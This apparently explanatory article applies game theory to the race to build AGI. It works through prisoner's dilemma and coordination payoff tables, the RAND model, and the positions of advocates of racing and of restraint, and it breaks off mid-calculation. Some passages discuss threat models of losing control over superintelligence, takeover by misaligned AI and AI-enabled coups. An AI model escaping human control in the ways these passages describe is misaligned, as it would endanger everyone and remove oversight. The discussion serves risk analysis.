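# Game theory of the race to AGI: who drives it, why, and what would change it

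## What an AGI race is and how game theory describes it

The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the competition among companies and governments to be the first to build an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans do. Researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to examine why the competitors hurry and what would make them slow down. They have applied it to AI since at least 2016, when Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of teams that skimp on safety to finish first.

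Definitions of AGI differ in ways that affect the models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a technology that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. It also assumes that AGI is a sharp break with existing AI and that exactly one country gets there first, with rewards unlike anything current products earn, so the race has a finishing line. The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has no finishing line. Its two firms keep growing more capable, and each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is about superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all work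 of economic value, but the states in its model face much the same choice.

Rival AI developers can race or pace. Racing means developing as fast as possible at the expense of safety work. Developers who pace keep to a speed that safety research and institutions can match. Testing what a model can do and releasing it in stages lower the risk of an accident but delay the product, so Roussel and colleagues treat safety as a tax on capability. Industry leaders have advocated both approaches. Abraham and colleagues recount that in 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team towards 60-hour weeks to win the AGI race. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, and several rival chief executives soon voiced support.

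### Path risk

Most early work on AI safety concerned the finished system, especially misalignment, the danger that an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, asked instead how much harm the struggle to build AGI could do before any AGI exists. Danger that comes from the competition is called path risk. Young compares it to passengers in a car who fight over the steering wheel and crash before they arrive. Developers in a hurry may drop precautions or deploy untested systems. A government may attack a rival's programme, or start a war, merely because it believes the rival is ahead.

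A rough way to separate path risk from misalignment is to imagine one careful developer with no competitors. Path risk would disappear, but the developer could still build a misaligned system. In practice the two overlap, since a lab that cuts safety work to save a few months makes a misaligned system more likely, and that added risk counts as path risk. Young suggests that the competition may be the greater near-term threat to human survival, but supports this ranking mostly by analogy with the nuclear arms race and doesn't estimate either danger. The distinction is useful even if the ranking is wrong, because better engineering cannot remove labs' incentive to hurry.

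### Players, strategies and payoffs

In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that stands for everything the player cares about in that outcome.

The players in an AGI race could be the frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models), the investors who finance them, the United States and China. Abraham and colleagues use two countries and assume that governments steer their companies. Fudenberg and Koh use two profit-maximising firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Young uses a mixture of states and private labs. None of the three includes investors as players. The choice of players matters because a government presumably cares about the deaths of its citizens, whereas a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's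 model cares about a disaster only because its profits stop.

A dominant strategy is one that gives a player the best outcome whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about being together than about which shop they go to. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory does not determine which one they will pick.

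A simple model of a two-sided race, based on the approach of Abraham and colleagues, shows the difference between the two games that most of the debate is about. Reaching AGI first is worth 10 and reaching it second is worth 2, and the difference of 8 is the first-mover advantage. If both sides choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one side races, it has a three in four chance of being first. If one or both sides race, each side bears an expected loss of 1 from a possible disaster.

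If both sides pace, each then expects 6. If only one races, it expects 7, which is 8 minus the disaster cost, and its rival expects 3. If both race, each expects 5. Both tables below list A's payoff before B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma (disaster cost 1) | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

A does better by racing whatever B does: it gets 7 instead of 6 if B paces, and 5 instead of 3 if B races. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy for A, and by symmetry for B, so they get 5 each when both would have got 6 by pacing. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game, now called the prisoner's dilemma, at RAND in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each gains by betraying the other, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed.

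Now raise the disaster cost from 1 to 3 and leave everything else alone.

| Coordination game (disaster cost 3) | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B paces, A now prefers to pace, because pacing gives it 6 and racing gives it 5. If B races, A still prefers to race, because racing gives it 3 and pacing gives it 1. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. This is a coordination game, sometimes called a trust dilemma. Political scientists know it as the Stag Hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Hunters who all hold their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing.

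With these numbers, A should pace only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to pace. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, thought that the fear of being exploited, here the payoff of 1 for pacing alone, drives such situations more than anything else. If that payoff rose to 2, A would need only even odds. Jervis's other ways to encourage cooperation follow from the same tables: increasing the benefit of joint restraint, reducing the gain from exploiting the other side, making mutual racing more harmful, or giving each side better grounds to expect cooperation.

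### Playing more than once

Both tables describe a single choice, but real developers keep revising their plans, and repetition can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, imagine that the payoffs in the first table recur every year and that each side follows a grim trigger, meaning it paces until the other side races once, then races forever. A player who keeps pacing gets 6 every year, while one who starts racing gets 7 in the first year and 5 in each later year, gaining 1 at first and losing 1 every year after that.

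Whether that is a good trade depends on patience, measured by δ, the weight a player puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. The future losses add up to δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which equals δ/(1 − δ). This is at least as large as the immediate gain of 1 when δ is one half or more, so pacing can hold here if each side values next year at least half as much as this one. More generally, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation when the game has no known last round, a result known as the folk theorem. If the last round is known, both sides race in it because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they race in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

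Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI fits this picture badly in one respect, because the game ends once somebody builds it. In their model, the contest has some probability of ending in each round, and cooperation is easier to sustain when that probability is low. In the example above, a yearly chance of ending has the same effect as impatience. A player who weighs next year at 0.9, but sees a one-in-two chance that the race ends first, has an effective weight of 0.45, which is too low for the grim trigger to deter it. (This calculation excludes the prize for AGI, which adds to the temptation whenever the first-mover's edge outweighs the shared cost.) A threat of punishment also requires that someone notice the offence, so it is important to have verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping to a promised limit.

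In evolutionary game theory, players copy the strategies that earn more instead of calculating which is best. Racing or pacing can spread through a population this way.

### From patent races and arms races to AGI

Economists modeled technological races long before the race to AGI. In Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), the date a firm finishes depends on its research spending and on chance, and the first to finish wins the whole prize. With more rivals, each firm spends less but the invention arrives sooner. Each still spends more than would be best for society, because it ignores how its own speed reduces its rivals' chances. Dasgupta and Stiglitz, in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), likewise found that a market can produce "excessively fast research". Later models let firms watch one another. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985),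 Harris and Vickers found that the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Gilbert's survey of this literature, *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*, explains that a follower who is far enough behind cannot win and so has no reason to continue. When luck also affects progress, followers can catch up or overtake the leader. Harris and Vickers found in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) that the leader then works harder than the follower, and that efforts increase as the gap closes.

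The other set of ideas comes from the Cold War. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow between two rational players as each came to fear what the other feared. The result would be preemption, which means attacking, or in the AI case deploying a system, for fear that a rival will do so first. Jervis wrote about a slower process, the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast. Jervis also cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the Persian–Afghan border. The memorandum recommended building after it considered the cases in which Britain built, Russia built, or both did, but it left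 out the case in which neither did.

Models of an AGI race add to those of patent races and nuclear deterrence a loss that falls on the winner and the losers alike. The loser of a patent race loses money, but the invention does not ruin the firm that made it. In nuclear deterrence, an attacker suffers because the victim strikes back. A shared catastrophe, such as the loss of control over a very capable system, harms every racer without any retaliation, whoever caused it. Fudenberg and Koh say this shared danger distinguishes their model from older models of research races. They express it as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard rate of 5 percent a year means a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. In their model, the rate depends on how far the more capable firm's systems exceed what safety research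 can handle, so a pause does not end the danger until safety research catches up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) combines the shared danger with a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, and disputes the intuition, familiar from mutually assured destruction, that a large enough catastrophe makes everyone hold back.

### Five positions on the race

Analysts disagree about which of the two tables is closer to the truth and who the players are. Advocates of racing hold that speed is the best response whatever rivals do. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as warning that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Katzke and Futerman, among others, argue that the great powers face a trust dilemma, in which each side benefits from restraint if it can trust the other to do the same.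 Young proposes a consortium of developers that pools research and excludes cheats, so that members lose more by defecting than they gain. Hendrycks and colleagues, and separately the AI Futures Project, describe how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres could keep the United States and China cooperating. Others attribute the race to market competition, in which each firm may reason that if it slows down, a competitor will press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh ask when self-interested firms in such a market would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

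## The case for racing

Advocates of racing argue that a state should try to reach AGI before its rivals because the winner could dominate everyone else. They add that rivals will keep building whatever happens, so a state that pauses gives up its lead and remains exposed to the danger. Most advocates have the United States and China in mind.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes this view but lists its premises. The argument for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, and that a country that controls it while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to take control of the world. It also assumes that each nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that another power is already racing or likely to start. There would be no urgent need to race without a rival, and the loser might catch up later if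 the advantage were not decisive.

### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the case for racing in his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that superintelligent systems working on weapons could compress decades of military progress into a few years, so a country only one to three years ahead might be just as dominant, perhaps even able to disable a rival's nuclear forces. Critics doubt that winning the race would be so decisive.

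Aschenbrenner expected China to compete hard once its leaders took AGI seriously. By 2024, China could make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and in ten years it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal algorithms from poorly guarded American labs. A treaty would be unstable, because a government worried enough about superintelligence to sign one would also see how much it could gain by breaking it.

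The essay argues that a lead can improve safety by giving a country time to be cautious. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical point to check its systems, while a country two months ahead would lose its lead if it did the same. This answers the charge that racers ignore the danger, but a lead improves safety only if the leader does stop.

Similar ideas spread in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, policymakers came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" in its title. It opens with a statement in which President Trump calls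 unchallenged technological dominance a national security imperative. Its introduction, which the think tank CNAS reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

That is a weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's, since a country can profit from a large share of the AI market without any single moment of victory. Beall (2025) told a congressional committee that the United States is in a familiar race with China for a commercial and military edge and an unprecedented race towards superintelligence. Evidence that countries benefit from leading in AI supports competing in the first race, but it does not show that a country should skip safety work to win the second.

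The argument comes up most often against proposals to stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. James Pethokoukis replied for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) that a ban would help China. AEI pointed to Alibaba, according to Roussel and colleagues, because its chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence and more than 53 billion dollars of investment. In September 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, likewise objected to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, arguing that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage and leave the underlying risks in place.

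Some Democrats also oppose slowing down. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, Democratic congressman Liccardo (2026) argues that no regulation will stop AI development and that slowing down would let China write the rules for the next century. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump refused. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China.

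Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention two further arguments that do not depend on China. AGI that works as intended could cure diseases and raise living standards, so people would benefit from having it sooner. Research on controlling AI may also need the most capable systems, both to study and to use as research assistants. If so, slower development would slow the safety work too, and a pause would improve safety less than its supporters expect.

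### One round of the RAND model

The earlier payoff tables are examples of the model by Abraham and colleagues, which reduces the dispute to four numbers. Two countries choose once, at the same time, whether to pace or race. The first to reach AGI gets A, and the other gets B, which is still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If only one country races, the one that paces still has a probability x of coming first, where x is less than one half. If either races, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Neither loses c if both pace, so c measures only path risk.

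One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Race** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Against a rival that paces, racing is better when

(1 − x)A + xB − c > 0.5A + 0.5B.

Subtracting the right-hand side from both sides and moving c across gives

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The first bracket is the amount by which racing alone raises a country's chance of winning, and the second is what it gains by being first instead of second. Their product is the racing edge. Against a rival that races, both countries bear the cost c anyway, so racing is better by the full edge, however large c is. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if the edge exceeds c, and a coordination game if c exceeds the edge.

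Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and the slower country has a 30 percent chance of winning. The racing edge is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows the payoffs for one cost below 16 and one above it, with country 1's payoff listed first.

| Outcome | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Only country 1 races | 66, 34 | 56, 24 |
| Only country 2 races | 34, 66 | 24, 56 |
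| Both race | 50, 50 | 40, 40 |

When c is 10, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 50. When c is 20, mutual racing is still stable, but so is mutual pacing, because a country that races while its rival paces gets 56 instead of 60.

Aschenbrenner's claims can be expressed as values for these numbers. If the loser of the race faces subjugation, B could be −100 instead of 20, which raises the edge from 16 to 40. Abraham and colleagues keep B positive, but the condition depends only on the difference between A and B. If a slower country also has only a 10 percent chance of winning, the edge reaches 80. Someone who expects the second country to catch up quickly might set B at 60. With the original x, the edge is then 8, and even a cost of 10 produces a coordination game.

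It is easier to judge c as the added chance of catastrophe multiplied by the resulting loss. If racing adds a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, c reaches 16 when the loss is 320, or 3.2 times the value of winning. People will put the loss far higher than that if they have human extinction in mind, and lower if they are thinking of a serious but recoverable accident.

### Many rounds before AGI

Abraham and colleagues also model a game in which countries repeat this choice each round until AGI arrives. If AGI does not arrive in a given round, which has probability p, each country collects an interim return, such as income from ordinary AI products. A country's return is C if both pace, D if both race, F if it races alone and E if it paces alone.

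In the first version, each country picks a speed and keeps to it. On average there are p/(1 − p) rounds of interim returns before AGI, which is 1 round when p is 0.5 and 9 rounds when p is 0.9. Mutual pacing holds if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, with c = 10, suppose that pacing together returns 4 a round and racing alone returns 3. If p is 0.5, a country expects 60 + 4 = 64 from pacing and 66 + 3 = 69 from racing alone, so it races. If p is 0.9, it expects 60 + 36 = 96 from pacing and 66 + 27 = 93 from racing alone, so it paces. The expected wait is then long enough for pacing's higher return each round to outweigh racing's advantage of 6 at the finish.

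Abraham and colleagues list a high p among the conditions that favour restraint, but in this version that is true only if pacing brings higher interim returns than racing. A high p means a longer wait, which gives more weight to interim returns, whichever choice they favour. A developer that releases products sooner may well take customers from slower rivals. If racing alone returns 6 a round instead of 3, and c rises to 20, pacing still wins by 64 to 62 when p is 0.5, but racing wins by 110 to 96 when p is 0.9.

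Restraint is easier to sustain when a country can respond to what its rival does. If both countries follow a grim trigger, mutual pacing holds when

c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a cheat gives up, namely freedom from the shared cost and the difference in interim returns between mutual pacing and mutual racing. The right side is what the cheat gains from a one-round head start, namely a better chance of winning if AGI comes in that round and a higher return if it does not.

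Here c is 10 again, and the returns are 4 for mutual pacing, 3 for mutual racing and 6 for racing alone. If p is 0.2, the left side is 10.25 and the right side is 13.4, so a country cheats. If p is 0.5, the left side is 11 and the right side is 9.5, so pacing holds even though racing alone brings in more money each round. If p is 0.9, the left side is 19 and the right side is 4.3, so pacing holds by a wider margin.

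A high p favours restraint here because a head start improves the odds of winning only if AGI arrives before the rival reacts. If the chance of that is one in ten, an edge of 16 has an expected value of 1.6, while the lower returns from mutual racing are likely to last for many rounds. The argument requires C, the payoff when both countries pace, to be larger than D, the payoff when both race. If D is larger, a longer wait eventually makes cheating more attractive.

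A round is in effect the time a rival needs to notice the cheating and match it. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in any year, p is 0.8 for a country that takes a year to respond and about 0.98 for one that takes a month. Faster detection therefore raises p, just as a more distant AGI would. Abraham and colleagues hold p constant but acknowledge that accumulated research could make AGI more likely with each round. Restraint that works while AGI is far off could then fail as AGI gets close, which is when Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to break down.

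### Testing the assumptions

The assumption that exactly one country builds AGI may exaggerate the gap between first and second place. Abraham and colleagues note that a follower might benefit from the leader's work, and that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If B were larger than A, racing to be first would bring no gain. Theft would also narrow the gap. Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal a finished American system. If that raised the value of second place to 80, the edge in the example would fall from 16 to 4. Unless the labs were secured, as Aschenbrenner urged, the American lead would then justify much less risk. Abraham and colleagues also treat it as certain that somebody will build AGI. Roussel and colleagues found that moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause rational under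 a wider range of conditions.

Events in 2026 fit poorly with the assumption that governments steer their companies. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI developers increasingly believed a slowdown might soon be necessary, though no lab could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had asked Washington to support an international framework for slowing development. In September, David Sacks, formerly Trump's lead adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they wished. He wanted product liability, not a system of government approvals, to discipline the industry (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A government that lets its companies set the pace is not making the choice it makes in the model. The companies may then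 be in a prisoner's dilemma even if their countries are not.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risk. Suppose country 1 puts the cost at 10 and country 2 puts it at 20, and each knows the other's estimate. Country 1 races whatever country 2 does. Country 2 would pace if its rival were equally worried, but against a rival that races it gets 40 from racing and 24 from pacing, so it races too. The less worried country therefore decides the outcome. An American advocate of racing can argue that if Beijing were indifferent to the danger, the United States would have to race, however seriously Americans took it. A Chinese advocate could say the same about Trump, who according to Garekar dismisses the labs' safety concerns.

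The two countries in the model are also equally capable. When Roussel and colleagues gave one a lead, the pressure to race was strongest when the lead was small. With a larger lead, the leader could sometimes pause while the other country raced to catch up. This supports Aschenbrenner's preference for a comfortable lead, but it also means a country with such a lead has less need to race.

In the model, racing does the same harm whether one country races or both do. This strengthens the case for racing, because once the rival races, slowing down makes nobody safer. Suppose instead that one racer does harm of 10 and two racers do harm of 30. If its rival races, a country now gets 34 by pacing and 30 by racing, so it should pace. If its rival paces, it gets 66 by racing and 60 by pacing, so it should still race. Each country wants to do the opposite of the other, as in the game of chicken. Abraham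 and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they produce it by changing the model in other ways, such as making the slower country more likely to win. They list the possibility that two racers cause more danger than one as a question for later work.

### What follows for advocates of racing

The model most clearly supports the case against pausing alone. In both columns of the table, the worst outcome for a country is to pace while its rival races. ITIF's objection to an American ban follows if China would carry on regardless. Countries can also race without denying the danger, since both countries in the prisoner's dilemma know about the cost of 10 and race anyway.

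Even when the danger outweighs the racing edge, a country needs good reason to trust its rival before pacing. If c is 20, pacing yields 4 more than racing if the rival paces and 16 less if the rival races, so pacing is the better choice only if the rival is at least 80 percent likely to pace. In general, the required confidence is the racing edge divided by c. If c were 100, it would fall to 16 percent, so a country that fears a very large catastrophe can pace with much less trust.

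Whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the values of A, B, x and c, which Abraham and colleagues do not estimate. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI based on the work of Roussel and colleagues, identifies the same gap in the American Enterprise Institute's argument. The Institute takes for granted that the harm from losing control of superintelligence would be smaller than the benefit of supremacy. That judgement could change. In *FP! Week In Review #43*, Pethokoukis (2026) still favoured continued progress and doubted that governments would do much to delay it, but acknowledged that fear of self-improving AI might lead to a slowdown.

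The model also does not support rejecting a slowdown that would bind both countries. Each gets 60 if both pace, compared with 50 or 40 if both race, so both would gain from an agreement that they could enforce. Aschenbrenner answers that such an agreement is out of reach, a claim about verification and enforcement that the model cannot settle. Another possible answer is that delay itself is harmful. Abraham and colleagues include no loss from reaching AGI later. If late medicines and lost growth lowered each country's payoff from mutual pacing by 12, to 48, both would prefer the race with c at 10. Pethokoukis makes this kind of argument when he complains that a moratorium would delay innovation. Its strength depends on how much people would lose by waiting, whatever China does.

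## The case for restraint between states

Advocates of restraint accept that AGI could be enormously powerful, and they appeal to national interest just as advocates of racing do. They argue that a race would endanger every country in it so badly that each should prefer to develop AGI more slowly if its rivals do too. In the RAND model's terms, they believe the shared harm from a race exceeds the advantage a country gains by racing, so the obstacle to restraint is a lack of trust between countries.

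*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the two premises of the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, put their survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. The paper argues that if both are true, a race is also likely to cause a war between great powers, a loss of control over the system, or a dangerous concentration of power at home.

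### Three dangers for the winner

To give one state a decisive advantage, superintelligence would have to enable it to destroy a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. China or Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence. Either might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

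Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid such an attack. Rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States might hide the project, but the electricity use, supply chains and construction work would probably give it away. Or rivals might hold back because they expected to win, which requires a contest so close that nobody is far enough ahead to slow down for safety. Racing also brings no lasting lead if rivals can steal the system, and preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

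Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the first premise makes it worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army would also be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped control. To beat rival AI systems as well as armies, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

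The third danger is a coup, which is possible even if the owner keeps control of the system. The company, project leader or security agency that ran it would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so seizing power would be much easier. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect.

The prediction of war is the most doubtful of the three. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, especially while politicians dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might take that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race would also raise tensions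 over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Katzke and Futerman's argument applies best to governments that understand both the prize and the danger, because a government that believes only in the prize will race without fear. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the Trump administration is close to this position, since it seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

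### From danger to a trust dilemma

In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p expects 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better when p is above one in nine. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to choose restraint. The threshold is this low because of the large gap between 10 and 2, which Katzke and Futerman chose to represent extreme danger and did not measure.

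In another example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and considers that outcome just as bad. It therefore builds, accepting a 10 percent chance of human extinction. It would hold back if some assurance lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

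Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in three steps. The table shows one state's payoff in each outcome. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

| Payoffs after each step | Both pace | It races alone | Both race | It paces alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
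| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first step reflects five separate routes to catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that obeys its owner, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving alignment would remove only the first. Racing also weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, and a test that reveals a danger is of little use to a developer who cannot stop without falling behind.

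The second step reflects doubt that the winner would dominate the loser. The third adds the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and agreed testing rules, and the possibility that states could deter each other from racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about deterrence because threats of sabotage could escalate.

Only the last row is a coordination game, in which a state should pace if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to pace. In the row above, a state loses nothing by racing if its rival paces, and gains by racing if its rival also races. The conclusion therefore seems to depend on benefits that states have yet to arrange. But the first step lowers the payoff only when both states race, although a catastrophe caused by a lone racer would also hurt everyone. If we also subtract 1 from both states' payoffs when only one races, the third row becomes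 a coordination game without any bonus for cooperation. Racing alone then yields 2 and pacing alone yields −1, so a state should pace if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pace.

These tables treat the rival's choice as given. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless, but they deny that any state is in that situation. A country that races persuades its rival that restraint is hopeless, so believing there is a race can start one. In 2025 they saw little sign of a race between governments. Public investment in the most advanced systems was small, researchers still moved between countries, and developers gave away many leading models.

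More than a year later, Rendall and colleagues still judge that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". They add that the US government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which hardly fits an all-out race. China's public behaviour does not rule out a secret programme, but it gives an American government some reason to think its own choice could affect China's.

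### Would the winner dominate?

*The Manhattan Trap* shares an assumption with advocates of racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) traces the idea to Aschenbrenner and to Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that AI may advance in many steps, none of them decisive. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A wide gap would be hard to keep, since rivals can steal the leader's models, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage its data centres. AI that improved itself could open a gap suddenly, but such rapid progress would also make it more likely that no country controlled the resulting AI.

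The dispute is sharpest over nuclear weapons. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost has kept countries from being able to disarm each other. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million, the defender runs out of money first. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware by a factor of ten or more for the country that leads in AI. If its interceptors cost 100,000 dollars each, they would be cheaper than the missiles they stop, and building more would make sense. The leader could also afford large fleets of satellites to look for submarines and underwater drones to follow them.

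Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted this on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the oceans are vast and noisy, and the defender can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. One surviving submarine may carry up to 200 warheads. A summary of the episode, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, points out that even a first strike destroying 95 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would leave enough weapons for unacceptable retaliation. Economic superiority does not remove this deterrent either. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on the issues Russia cares about most.

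The sceptics have the stronger case as long as defenders have time to respond, because an attacker must succeed almost completely. The satellites and interceptors Pimpale describes would take years to build, and everyone would see them being built, though a poorer rival might not be able to keep up. Lalwani concedes that very rapid AI progress could change this conclusion.

If nuclear deterrence holds, finishing second is less frightening and restraint is easier. Rivals also have less reason to attack a leader, so deterrence removes part of Katzke and Futerman's argument as well as part of the motive for racing. In the short run, however, what states believe may matter more than what is technically possible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think a decisive advantage may be impossible but warn that a rival who fears one may still take extreme preventive action.

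### When a pause serves self-interest

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a state did better by pausing. Two states choose once, at the same time. A state that pauses will not cause a catastrophe if it wins, while a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing one. A safe win is worth 1. Four quantities then decide the result:

- The capability gap is the leader's head start, which is zero when the two states are equal.
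- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, so when W is 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states, and it can be larger than the value of winning.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, represents doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is high, a head start or a burst of speed improves the odds less.

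Suppose the states are equal, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds by e^(0.15/σ) = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, which raises its chance of winning to about 82 percent.

If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races alone expects

0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C) ≈ 0.695 − 0.123C.

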